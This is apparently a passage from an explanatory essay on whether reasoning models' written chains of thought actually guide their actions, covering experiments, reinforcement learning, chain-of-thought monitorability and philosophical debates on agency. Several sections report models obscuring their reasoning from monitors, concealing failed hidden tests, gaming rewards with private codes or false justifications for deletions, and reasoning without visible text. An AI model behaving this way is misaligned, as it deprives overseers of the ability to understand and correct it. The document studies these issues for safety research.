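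On its own, this doesn't prove that the later text made no difference, because a model that always refused at one cut and always complied at the next would score 0 at both. The researchers therefore also looked for places where the text swung from favouring refusal to favouring compliance, or the reverse. They found such swings in 15 to 34 percent of texts. They sampled 100 replies from before and after each swing, and 71 to 92 percent of the swings had no significant effect. In about three quarters of the swings, at least 95 percent of the replies before it were already going the same way. When a swing did have a significant effect, the replies nearly always moved in the same direction as the text.

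Inserted text had a larger effect. When the reasoning began with "Let's think about safety first", Olmo-3-7B-Think complied with 31 percent of harmful requests, down from 71 percent, and refused 49 percent of harmless ones, up from 21 percent. Changing the reasoning could therefore change what the model did, but the inserted sentence mostly made it more likely to refuse requests of both kinds. To meet the content condition, the reasoning would have to address what made a particular request harmful or harmless.

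### Deciding first and explaining afterwards

*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* compares reasoning before acting, the usual order, with acting before reasoning. Its models take a camera image and choose where a car should go, for instance to find the exit of a car park.

With the usual order, the written reasoning strongly influenced these choices. The model's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and mistaken commands, was 72.1 percent with its own reasoning. The score fell to 11.8 percent when the researchers substituted a text that didn't match the scene, and to 16.8 percent when they kept the model's own description but randomly changed the direction words. Unlike the edit to the lock statements, this last change also affected the conclusion, since the reasoning normally ended by naming the direction to take.

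The same substitutions made little difference when the model had to plot points along a path. The average error rose from 1.83 metres to 2.00 with the mismatched text and to 1.88 with the changed directions. A phrase such as "turn right" identifies a command but gives little information about where each point should go, so the model presumably relied more on the image.

Models that decided first and explained afterwards did slightly better, with an F1 score of 74.5 percent. Models trained with no reasoning scored 73.5. These models had different training, so the order may not explain the difference. But one model trained on both orders also did better when it decided first, scoring 74.0 percent compared with 71.7 when it reasoned first. In a test with a robot arm, the success rate was 62.0 percent without reasoning, 67.1 with reasoning first and 69.2 with the decision first.

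Text can therefore control an action without improving it. When a strong model can already read the signs in the image, writing a description adds a step where it can make a mistake. A weaker driving model did better when it reasoned first (68.9 percent, against 63.7 without reasoning), and so did the strong model when it learned from more concise and better organised reasoning. However, an explanation written after an action doesn't help anyone who wants to review the action before it happens.

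### Why the results differ

Actions appeared to depend heavily on the written reasoning in the file, grid and driving experiments, but hardly at all in the refusal experiments. Differences between models can't fully explain this, because Qwen3-8B was in both the file and refusal experiments, and gpt-oss-20b in both the grid and refusal experiments.

The tasks differ in how much the model has to work out. It must combine events from several turns to know whether a file is locked, and compare a record of moves with several strategies to identify an opponent. But it can often recognise a dangerous request on reading it, much as the models in Cox and colleagues' tests recognised an anachronism. The model then has less left to work out, and a long written reasoning text may mostly restate what it has already recognised.

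The researchers also made different comparisons. Swapping or inserting text shows what a model would do if its reasoning were different, while comparing replies with and without reasoning shows how often the reasoning a model normally writes changes its reply. If an early leaning usually shapes the reasoning, altering the text can have a large effect even when letting the model reason has a small one. The result from the inserted safety sentence suggests that something like this happens with refusals.

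The effect also depends on which sentence changes. Text that names a different action has a large effect, especially when the model must act immediately. Changing a fact has little effect if the conclusion drawn from it stays in the text. The poker results fit this pattern, since the models followed their stated decisions far more reliably than Haiku followed its stated rule.

Even the figures for when an action settles are based on different measures. In the grid, Okcu and colleagues recorded when the most likely move stopped changing. In the cooperation game, the researchers recorded when the probability stopped moving away from its final value, a stricter standard that gives a later point. This difference may explain some of the gap between 49 and 98 percent.

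Researchers could reduce these differences by applying the locked-file design to refusals. They would need pairs of requests that differ in one fact, such as whether the user owns the account they want to get into, and a model that helps with one and refuses the other. They could then swap the reasoning written for the two requests. If the model's action changed to match the swapped reasoning, the reasoning would be able to override the model's initial tendency to help or refuse. If the action stayed the same, that initial tendency would have determined it despite the reasoning.

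## How training changes the link between reasoning and action

Most of the experiments so far tested models without training them further. Further training could change the results, because it affects both what a model writes and how much its next action depends on that text. Reinforcement learning usually scores only the outcome of a task, and the strength of its effect on the reasoning text depends on how hard the task is.

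### What outcome rewards reinforce

In a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same task and the software scores each one. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, write the comparison between attempt $k$ and the rest of its group as:

$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R) + \epsilon}$$

Here $R_k$ is the attempt's score, the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's scores, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes the attempt's tokens more likely if $A_k$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. This normally applies to every token the model wrote, in both the reasoning and the answer.

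Suppose the disk assistant has to free up space without breaking any program, and some programs keep files in unexpected folders. In two of four attempts, it writes a list of which program uses which folder, and succeeds. In the other two, it skips the list and deletes something a program needed. The scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the values of $A_k$ are about 1, 1, −1 and −1. Training therefore makes the assistant more likely to write the list.

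If the user instead names one folder to delete, the assistant will probably succeed all four times. Every score then equals the average and every $A_k$ is zero, so these attempts don't change the model, even though one text might give the right reason for the action, another a wrong reason and a third no reason. Training on hard tasks can still change the reasoning on easy ones, because the same network writes both and its habits carry over. Some developers also penalise length, which would favour leaving out unneeded text.

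Even on a hard task, training can reward a model for writing something false. If the score counts only how much storage space the model frees, training will make it write "There is a cloud copy, so deletion is safe" more often as long as writing this leads to more deletions, whether or not a copy exists.

Korbak and colleagues expect the more severe harms from AI to require sophisticated planning and reasoning. If so, the written reasoning that matters most for safety should come from hard tasks, where the model needs it.

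### Mixed results on readability

Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how well an observer can tell what a model is doing, for instance by reading its reasoning. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes the earlier evidence on reinforcement learning as inconsistent, since some models learned to obscure their reasoning during training while others kept writing legibly. Scoring the reasoning itself is a known danger, because a model penalised for writing text that looks bad may stop writing it without changing its behaviour.

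In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use had not meaningfully reduced monitorability. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can raise monitorability when the training tasks have answers that software can check. But training on very hard tasks produced almost no gain, and written reasoning on harder test problems was consistently less monitorable.

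That last result need not conflict with the argument about hard tasks, because a model can rely more on its written reasoning while a reader learns less from it. A long derivation gives the model more to use but also leaves more room for gaps. The same study found that monitorability was often higher when attention from the answer went less to the reasoning and more to the prompt. Attention is only a rough guide to influence, but this finding is a reason not to treat a gain in monitorability as proof that the answer depends more on the reasoning.

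### Models that could not control what they wrote

If a model could control what its written reasoning says and still solve the problem, the text would be poor evidence of what produced the answer. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported a test of this ability, which the researchers call controllability, on over 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a problem with an instruction about the reasoning text, such as to write only in lowercase or avoid a certain word.

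*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, by Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, reports that thirteen reasoning-trained models followed instructions about how to write their reasoning between 0.1 and 15.4 percent of the time. The models often wrote that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. They controlled their final output much better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, controlled its reasoning 2.7 percent of the time and its final output 61.9 percent of the time.

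Larger models had somewhat more control over their written reasoning, but all models had less when they reasoned for longer. During one run of reinforcement learning on maths, the small open model OLMo-3-7B's control fell more than tenfold. This would be expected if the score depended only on the answer, because following an instruction about the reasoning text wouldn't raise the score. The OpenAI researchers say they don't yet understand why control is so low.

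Models' low control over their written reasoning fits the view that they do their calculation in the text and can't easily reword it without disturbing that calculation. But the cause may instead be that they have had little practice at following instructions about their reasoning, since developers train them to follow instructions in their replies. Reasoning can also be incomplete even when models have little control over it. The models in the hint experiments left things out without being told to.

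### What has changed since March

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied how four parts of development affect controllability and how much a model can do without written reasoning. The four parts are pretraining, in which a model first learns to predict text; the network's architecture; reinforcement learning; and training on data that other models wrote.

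Better pretraining raised the first measure. The researchers judged pretraining by perplexity, which for a text of $N$ tokens $t_1, \ldots, t_N$ is:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence that models with lower perplexity tend to have more ability without written reasoning. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8. A plausible reason for the link is that people often write down a result without the steps that led to it, so a network has to do some of those steps internally to predict the result. Some changes to the architecture also raised this ability, and draganover gives looped transformers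 as an example of an architecture that can add to it.

Reinforcement learning and model-written data could both raise controllability, although reinforcement learning lowered it in OLMo-3-7B in March. Both findings may be right, because the effect presumably depends on what the training rewards. The OLMo run used maths, while developers also train their main models to follow detailed instructions, and that skill might extend to the reasoning text.

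Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning text as developers scale them up.

Tests outside OpenAI support the same conclusion. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report for the UK AI Security Institute that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use, without being told to.

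Without writing out its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra also solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. For the best model the institute had tested before, the figure was 6 minutes. In September, *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that safety researchers thought Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text.

So the reassuring result from March applies to an older group of models. The new results don't show that reasoning text has stopped guiding actions, since a model that can solve a problem without writing may still use its written steps when it has them. But as models get better at solving problems without writing, they will succeed at more tasks whatever they write, and rewards for results will do less to keep the text tied to the action.

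### Rewarding text that makes a difference

Developers could also train for the link directly. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning for how much it reveals about the output. Their measure is conditional mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about the output $O$ from reading the reasoning $Z$ when one already knows the prompt $X$:

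$$I(O;Z \mid X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi(O \mid X,Z)}{\pi(O \mid X)}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns. Computing $\pi(O \mid X)$ exactly would require averaging over every text the model might write, so the researchers use a small sample. For each prompt $x$, the model writes $n$ pairs of reasoning text $z_i$ and output $o_i$, and each pair earns this reward:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{\ell_i}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1} + p_{i2} + \cdots + p_{in})/n}$$

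Here $p_{ik}$ is the probability of output $o_i$ given the prompt followed by text $z_k$. The fraction compares the output's probability after its own reasoning with its average probability after all the sampled texts. Dividing by the output's length $\ell_i$ stops long outputs from dominating.

Suppose the disk assistant writes four texts, two in favour of deleting the folder and two in favour of asking first. The probability of deletion is 0.9 after each of the first two and 0.1 after each of the others, so the average is 0.5. If we treat the deletion as a single token, the reward is $\log(0.9/0.5) \approx 0.59$ for a text that favours deletion and is followed by it. If deletion were equally likely after all four texts, the reward would be zero.

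This is a version of the swap that Mouseli and Moayedi made with the locked files, except that all the texts come from the same prompt. The probabilities are calculated with only the text varied, so the reward is high only if the text changes them. The text doesn't have to explain anything, so "I'll delete the folder" could earn as much reward as correctly explaining why deletion is sensible.

The average could also be high even if many texts were uninformative. The researchers therefore cap the reward at the 75th percentile of each group, so that making the most informative texts even more informative does not increase the reward.

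The model might also earn the reward with a private code, for instance by writing about plums before it deletes and kites before it asks. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues limit how far the model's way of turning text into output can move from that of the original model:

$$\max_\theta\; R_{\mathrm{MI}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\chi^2}^{\mathrm{cond}}(\pi_\theta \parallel \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \epsilon$$

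$R_{\mathrm{MI}}$ is the reward, focused on the least informative texts, and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. $D$ measures how much the outputs of the new model $\pi_\theta$ differ from those of the original $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ after the same prompt and text, and $\epsilon$ is the limit on that difference. The reward adjusts only the reasoning tokens, and the limit adjusts only the output tokens. A text about plums had no special connection with deletion in the original model, so giving it one raises $D$ toward the limit.

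### What the mutual-information training changed

Anwar and colleagues first tried to repair models whose reasoning had become less informative. They trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter reasoning, which lowered its monitorability on GPQA-Diamond from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. A language model scored monitorability by judging how complete and readable the reasoning was. The repair training recovered 56 percent of the loss on GPQA-Diamond, 42 percent on MMLU-Pro and 24 percent on AIME, and kept between 72 and 83 percent of the saving in tokens.

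In a second test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote computer programs that often failed hidden tests, and earlier training had taught it not to reveal this in its reasoning. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught 1.4 percent of these cases before the new training and 37.4 percent after it, while false alarms rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 percent. Rewarding the model only for writing more produced reasoning of about the same length but raised detection to just 3.9 percent, so the improvement came mainly from the content of the reasoning. Training without the limit on private codes raised detection to 54.5 percent, but false alarms reached 20.1 percent.

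The researchers also trained models with undamaged reasoning. Monitors then predicted unsafe responses better, and Bakker and Anwar (2026), in a summary with the same title as the paper, report that the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer. The better predictions are the more informative result, because the objective rewards relevance but the training used no labels for safe and unsafe behaviour.

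Training can make a model's text more informative in two ways, which Anwar and colleagues call revelation and replacement. In revelation, the model acts as before, but its text now shows what it is doing. In replacement, the model reasons differently and acts differently too. The Qwen model trained with this method solved more problems properly than any other version in the comparison, which suggests that some of the change was replacement. More informative text after such training therefore does not necessarily show what the model was doing before it.

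### Reasoning in tokens without ordinary meanings

Training can also produce text that is useful but has no ordinary meaning. Ramji and colleagues gave three small models 64 new tokens, named with letters such as A, F and BB, that had no meaning at the start. In their example, the model must find the distance to a town. A car drives there at 60 km/h, rests for half an hour and returns at 80 km/h, taking four hours in all. The model writes a string beginning "C AE F A BB D", then correctly answers 120 km.

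To make the tokens useful, the researchers first gave a model a problem, a written solution in prose, a string of the new tokens and the answer. They blocked the answer from attending to the prose, so any help from the solution had to pass through the positions of the new tokens. They then removed the prose and trained the model to write the tokens from the problem alone. After three rounds of this warm-up, they used GRPO to reward strings that led to good answers. No string could be longer than 128 tokens.

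These are results for Qwen3-8B. The token counts include the reply.

| Method | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens | HotpotQA score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.4% | 1,205 | 51.1 | 527 |
| Identical pause tokens | 78.6% | 142 | 49.0 | 173 |
| New tokens, reinforcement learning only | 82.0% | 118 | 49.0 | 149 |
| New tokens, warm-up and reinforcement learning | 90.8% | 144 | 58.8 | 171 |
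| Prose, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 92.6% | 1,671 | 58.1 | 735 |

After the full training, the model did about as well reasoning in the new tokens as in prose, at a fraction of the length. With reinforcement learning but no warm-up, it did slightly worse than before training. In this experiment, the model had to learn from reasoning in prose before rewards for results produced a useful code.

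Shuffling the tokens lowered the model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.6 to 82.8 percent, and cutting the string off after 32 tokens lowered it to 84.6 percent. Shuffling leaves the number of tokens unchanged, so the model was using more than the extra positions. But it still solved most of the problems with a shuffled string, so it relied only partly on the tokens. Pasting in a string from a different problem would show more directly whether the tokens hold information about the current one.

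On the harder AIME problems, the trained model scored 24.4 percent, against 25.6 percent with prose. It wrote 3,438 tokens on average, of which at most 128 could be the new tokens, so the rest were in its reply. The model had presumably moved much of its reasoning there, in ordinary, readable text.

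## Whether the text counts as the system's own deliberation

Suppose the disk assistant writes "deletion is permanent" and, because it wrote this, asks the user before deleting anything. Someone could still doubt that the assistant deliberated, perhaps because nothing in the system understands the sentence, or because it is unclear what "the assistant" refers to. The four conditions for guidance (openness, content, route and settling) are a place to start because experiments bear on most of them.

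### The four conditions applied to a model

Openness requires that different reasoning could still lead to a different action. This was true in the grid experiments, where a model given borrowed reasoning usually made the move that went with it. Most refusals, however, seem close to fixed before the model writes much. A random draw is neither necessary nor sufficient for openness. With the temperature at zero, the assistant would write the same text every time, but it might still ask before deleting because of what the text said. And if a random draw came out as "delete" whatever the reasoning contained, deliberation would have no effect on the action.

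The evidence on whether the content of the reasoning matters is mixed. Models used the numerical values of altered digits, but changing "locked" to "unlocked" in finished reasoning rarely changed which file the model moved. However, that edit left the written plan in place, and people also carry out decisions without reviewing their reasons.

A text could affect the action by accident. For example, the assistant might write about its worry over lost photographs at such length that it reaches its output limit, and the software ends the run before any delete call. The worry would be a reason to spare the folder and would also cause the folder to survive, but the assistant would not have decided to spare it, just as Davidson's climber did not decide to let go. Most of the experiments record only whether the action changed, so they would not distinguish this case from one in which the assistant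 decided to spare the folder.

As for whether the reasoning settles what a model does, the poker-playing models almost always took the action stated in their last line of reasoning. Conclusions are less stable over longer periods. An intention in Bratman's sense persists unless something relevant changes, but when the software drops old reasoning, as it does with gpt-oss, a decision recorded only there is lost even if nothing relevant has changed.

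### What the agent is

A single forward pass is a poor candidate for the agent. It takes the earlier reasoning as input and produces one token, so it neither wrote that reasoning nor completes the delete call. The trained network lasts longer, but the same weights are used in every conversation. The network may be deleting one user's folder while asking another user for permission, so no single conclusion determines what it does.

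The network together with its growing text is more promising. The text holds the considerations so far, each new sentence can change what follows, and a conclusion can keep affecting later sentences as long as the text containing it remains. In its discussion of the "unit of analysis", *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that a capacity missing from a bare model may appear once developers add tools or other agents.

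In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers defends a similar candidate. He argues that people talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware running it. He calls it a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that philosophers must eventually determine whether a model has a belief or only a quasi-belief.

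The agent might instead be the character in the text, a careful assistant who worries about photographs. Shanahan describes language models as playing roles, and adds that a model may play "a whole distribution of characters" at once. On this view, the reasoning belongs to the assistant roughly as a soliloquy belongs to Hamlet. But the delete call removes a real folder, outside the fiction, and we still need the network and the text to explain that.

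How we describe the experiments depends on what we count as the agent. Hao and colleagues inserted text expressing hatred of humans into a model's reasoning. If the agent is the network alone, they gave it a strange input, but if the agent also includes the text, they altered its train of thought.

### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argue that things outside the head can be part of a person's thinking. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players often turn a shape with a button to find out whether it fits. This takes about 300 milliseconds, including choosing the button, while turning the shape in the imagination takes about 1,000. If a brain implant did the same job as the button, we would call it thinking, so Clark and Chalmers say we should call this thinking too. Philosophers call the rule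 behind this argument the parity principle.

Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. He looks up the address of a museum and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers say that both believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before Otto looked it up and Inga recalled it, because the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. They also imagine a Twin Otto, identical to Otto from the skin inwards, who walks to 51st Street because that is the address written in his notebook.

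The locked-file experiment resembles the case of Twin Otto. When Mouseli and Moayedi swapped the reasoning but kept the network and the history the same, Qwen3-8B often moved a file that it never moved with its own reasoning.

Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's notebook part of his mind. He rarely acts without consulting it, can easily get at the information in it, trusts that information automatically, and consciously endorsed it when he wrote it down. They are unsure whether the last is necessary. A model's reasoning text is easy to get at, because it is part of the input to every later forward pass, but the model may not use it. *The Library Theorem* (2026), which applies the parity principle to models with external files, says a model that can already produce the answer and ignores the files is a closed system. By that standard, reasoning that has no effect on an action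 is not part of the thinking behind that action.

A model also does not automatically rely on its written reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B openly corrected altered sums in most of the texts that the Brown University researchers read. This seems a weak objection to counting the text as the model's own deliberation, since people sometimes distrust their memories too.

Endorsement matters more for interpreting the experiments, because researchers sometimes paste sentences into a model's reasoning. This is much like a case Clark and Chalmers raise, in which someone else slips an entry into Otto's notebook. They ask whether Otto would believe the entry, and give no general answer. If an entry counts as a thinker's own only when the thinker has endorsed it in the past, the pasted sentences are not the model's own thoughts, even when they control what it does.

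*Memory in the Loop* (2026) applies the notebook criteria to memory for AI agents. It proposes that a store inside the agent's process, which responds in about 100 microseconds, could count as extended working memory, while a networked store, which takes about 110 milliseconds, is an external tool that the agent consults. Clark and Chalmers would probably put less weight on speed. They describe a woman whose own memory is poorly connected to the rest of her mind, and say she still believes what she can retrieve.

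### The pencil and the mathematician

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse Clark of inferring that an object is part of a thinker from the claim that it interacts closely with the thinker. Nerves interact closely with the muscles they control without being part of them.

Adams and Aizawa say that we need to know what makes a process cognitive, and they propose that it must involve content that doesn't derive from social convention. The word "dog" means dog because English speakers use it that way, but a thought about a dog doesn't get its meaning that way. Otto's notebook and a model's reasoning text both contain only words, which get their meaning from convention.

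Clark replied that it is "almost unintelligible" to call a single part "cognitive", whether that part is a pencil or a neuron (quoted in *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2*, 2010). For him, what matters is whether the parts make up a thinking system. In a further exchange, he suggested that close interaction shows that a part belongs to a system, as it does for the two halves of a brain. *Notes on Clark's Review 4* (2010) answers that owning something doesn't make it a cognitive process, because one can also own a tool. Piredda's *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* (2017) defends the extended mind against both of Adams and Aizawa's objections.

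The notebook argument only partly settles the question for a language model. Everyone agrees that Otto and the mathematician think, and the dispute is about how far their thinking extends. Whether a network thinks at all is disputed, and giving it a notebook doesn't resolve that. But Clark's point about neurons applies here too, so the network and the text together might think even if neither does on its own.

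### Against calling the tokens thoughts

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) urge researchers to stop describing the tokens before an answer as thoughts. They object, for example, to the "aha moment" that DeepSeek reported in its R1 model. A person's "aha" may mark a sudden change of mind, but Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a model has no comparable internal state, because each forward pass differs from the last only in having one more input token.

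This argument is right about what the word "aha" adds, but it leaves out the computation that came before the word. The activations that made "aha" a likely next word may already have encoded a discovery. OLMo-3 wrote "wait" more often after errors, so such words can depend on the preceding text. That doesn't prove the model had an insight, but a person saying "aha" doesn't prove that the person had one either.

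Kambhampati and colleagues also cite evidence that a trace can help a model without being correct. Besides the swapped mazes, they describe question-answering experiments in which models trained on incorrect traces with correct answers did better than models trained on correct traces. DeepSeek-R1's traces were the most useful for training other models, but study participants found them the hardest to interpret. In another study, showing people the traces made them more likely to accept wrong answers.

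These are good reasons for users not to trust an answer just because its reasoning sounds plausible, but they are weaker reasons to deny that the model uses the text as reasoning. A mathematician can think with her notes even if they are full of mistakes and useless to anyone else.

As an alternative, Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the tokens work as an addition to the prompt. For a task $T$, there may be some extra text $PA$ that makes a correct solution more likely:

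$$P(\text{solution} \mid T + PA) > P(\text{solution} \mid T)$$

The extra text needn't make sense to people. But the formula doesn't show why the text helps. Either a meaningless string or a good reason could raise the probability, so the hypothesis is compatible with the view that models use what the words mean.

In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Kambhampati compares reasoning tokens to words that people mumble to jog their memory. He thinks models mostly perform "approximate retrieval", combining pieces of reasoning like those in their training data. An OpenAI model had just solved a famous open problem in mathematics, and the company's Sébastien Bubeck replies that it reasons as a human would. The model couldn't have retrieved a finished solution, since none existed. It may have retrieved the individual steps, but mathematicians also do much of their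 work by combining familiar steps into new proofs.

Kambhampati and colleagues claim only that the tokens need not have an interpretable meaning, and accept that some may. They treat tool calls separately, as commitments to the outside world that may be impossible to reverse. A delete call, for example, has to mean deletion to the program that carries it out. Their evidence comes mainly from puzzles and questions with right answers, and it doesn't establish how far the text before a tool call guides that call.

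### Sampling and commitment

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models are not morally responsible for what they do. In Keshet's view, responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments. Such an agent must have states that mean something to it, and must be able to regard its actions as its own. Keshet holds that these two abilities make up the free will that matters for responsibility, and that language models have neither.

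Keshet says a model's words, like a thermometer reading, have meaning only for the people who use them. If a thermometer wrongly reads 22°C, it is broken, but it doesn't hold a mistaken belief about the temperature. A reasoning model may write several explanations and select the most common one, but it doesn't recognise them as competing reasons or endorse any of them. Random sampling makes its output vary, but doesn't make the model the author of that output.

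Keshet is right that the random draw in sampling is not a choice. Similarly, in Schurger and colleagues' model, noise can determine when a person flicks a wrist without being that person's reason. But the system may still make choices, because the probabilities before the draw may depend on considerations in the text.

Keshet also contrasts statistical patterns with control by reasons. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against a similar move, which they call the redescription fallacy. People commit it when they conclude that models only predict tokens, on the grounds that developers first trained them to do that. This inference ignores later training for other purposes and confuses the training goal with a full description of what the trained network does. Davidson's hurricane is also relevant, because a statistical description of an event doesn't exclude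 a description in terms of reasons.

The demand for meaning is harder to meet. Millière and Buckner discuss Mollo and Millière's argument that training on human preferences favours internal states that help a model produce accurate answers. That training history could give the states the function of representing the world, and so content that doesn't depend on a reader's interpretation, which might satisfy Adams and Aizawa. Keshet also requires the content to mean something to the model itself, and experiments that swap or delete text can't show whether it does.

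Keshet points out that a model may say in one conversation that people should keep promises and defend breaking them in another. People are inconsistent too, but others can challenge them. Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, uses a test of this kind from the philosopher Robert Brandom, in which someone who gives a reason takes on a commitment and has to repair or withdraw it if it conflicts with something else they have said. We could test the disk assistant this way by asking why it deleted the folder after writing that deletion was permanent. Hao and colleagues' results are discouraging, because their models often gave unrelated explanations for the missing items.

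The participants in the choice-blindness experiment would also have failed such a test on the switched photographs. Keshet's argument doesn't deny them agency, because it requires only that people be able to own their actions, not that they always succeed. It also doesn't exclude people who lean towards a choice early. But a child can deliberate over which toy to take without being fully responsible for the choice. Even if models can't be morally responsible, that alone doesn't show that they can't deliberate.

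### Whether definitions of reasoning fit transformers

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, finds that most definitions describe reasoning as thinking about something logically and systematically. Højer argues that transformers don't fit them. A language model is a rule $\kappa$ that gives the probabilities of the next token for each context $x$, and training makes those probabilities match a body of text. Nothing in the training enforces logic. If a model seems logical, that is because its probabilities stay roughly the same when someone rewrites the context in a logically equivalent way, $t(x)$:

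$$d\big(\kappa(\cdot \mid x),\, \kappa(\cdot \mid t(x))\big) \le \epsilon$$

Here $d$ is the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose the disk assistant's next token starts either a delete call or a question. If the delete call has probability 0.60 after "nobody has touched it in two years" and 0.55 after "it has gone untouched for two years", the distance is 0.05. A perfectly consistent model would have a distance of zero. Since real models are often inconsistent, Højer recommends the word "inference", in its statistical sense, instead of "reasoning".

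People don't pass this test perfectly either. Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which people more readily accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is believable, and find a logical puzzle easier when it is about underage drinkers than about letters and numbers. Lampinen and colleagues found similar effects in language models. People therefore don't reason if reasoning requires perfect consistency. If approximate consistency is enough, we need to know how small $\epsilon$ has to be, and we can't determine that from how models generate tokens.

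Describing a model as a rule that maps its present context to its next token doesn't rule out reasoning. A person's next thought might also depend only on the present state of their brain, including their memories, and their surroundings. Højer acknowledges that transformers compute their probabilities quite differently from a simple statistical table. Much deliberation also isn't deductive. For example, a technician or an assistant who weighs permanent data loss against a need for disk space isn't following a logical rule.

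### The functional reading

Millière and Buckner think much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what reasoning is. Some philosophers set a demanding standard. Paul Boghossian, for example, holds that a person makes an inference only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion. Models can't meet this standard if they have no beliefs. But if taking premises to support a conclusion is itself an inference, it requires another inference of the same kind, and the regress that worried Ryle returns. Critics also object that the standard excludes unconscious reasoning and animal reasoning.

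A functional account instead concerns how one state leads to another. Nicholas Shea distinguishes steps that depend on particular contents, such as completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat", from steps that apply a general procedure, such as concluding "B" from "A" and "if A then B". That inference is general because it works whatever A and B are.

Transformers can learn general procedures. Wu and colleagues trained one to follow chains of variables in simple programs. It used shortcuts at first, but then developed a method that worked for any variables. Kim and colleagues found a general mechanism for syllogisms in language models, but conflicting knowledge about the world could override it. Millière and Buckner conclude that the case that language models reason is weak on the demanding accounts and increasingly good on the functional ones, at least in principle. They share some of Kambhampati's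 doubts about reasoning text, because a model doesn't necessarily use one written step to produce the next.

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager suggest in *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) that if language models think, they probably do so only by association. The thought "deletion is permanent" might then bring up "ask first" much as thunder brings lightning to mind. The text would influence the action, but one thought wouldn't be a reason for the next, so the model would hardly satisfy the content condition. Wu and colleagues' result shows that transformers aren't necessarily limited to association, though it comes from a network trained for one narrow task.

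Other philosophers argue directly that models have beliefs and desires. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever point out that people constantly say, and mean literally, that models answer questions. Only something with beliefs and intentions can answer a question, they argue, so we are justified in attributing those to models too. But we describe actions this way whatever caused them. Someone watching a model that Esakkiraja and colleagues had steered would say just as readily that it decided to set the volume to 100. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein think models represent the world, but doubt that models whose output varies so much with the prompt have stable beliefs.

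Patrick Butlin separates agency from desire. On his account, a system is an agent if it can learn to choose outputs that help it reach a goal over several steps, and many language agents arguably qualify. To have desires, it must also use its goals in practical reasoning and have learned a coherent set of them. Most language agents get their goals from designers, so they don't have desires in this sense. They could still deliberate, since the technician's goal also came from someone else.

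The functional reading also treats early leanings the same way in people and models. A technician who already leans towards deletion may still be deliberating, and so may an assistant whose tool choice a probe can predict, provided that a contrary fact would change the choice because of what the fact means.

The functional reading therefore gives different answers for different choices, as it would for people, who don't deliberate about everything they do. When Qwen3-8B chose which file to move, its written plan largely determined the command, so it came closer to deliberating about that choice than about most of the requests it refused.
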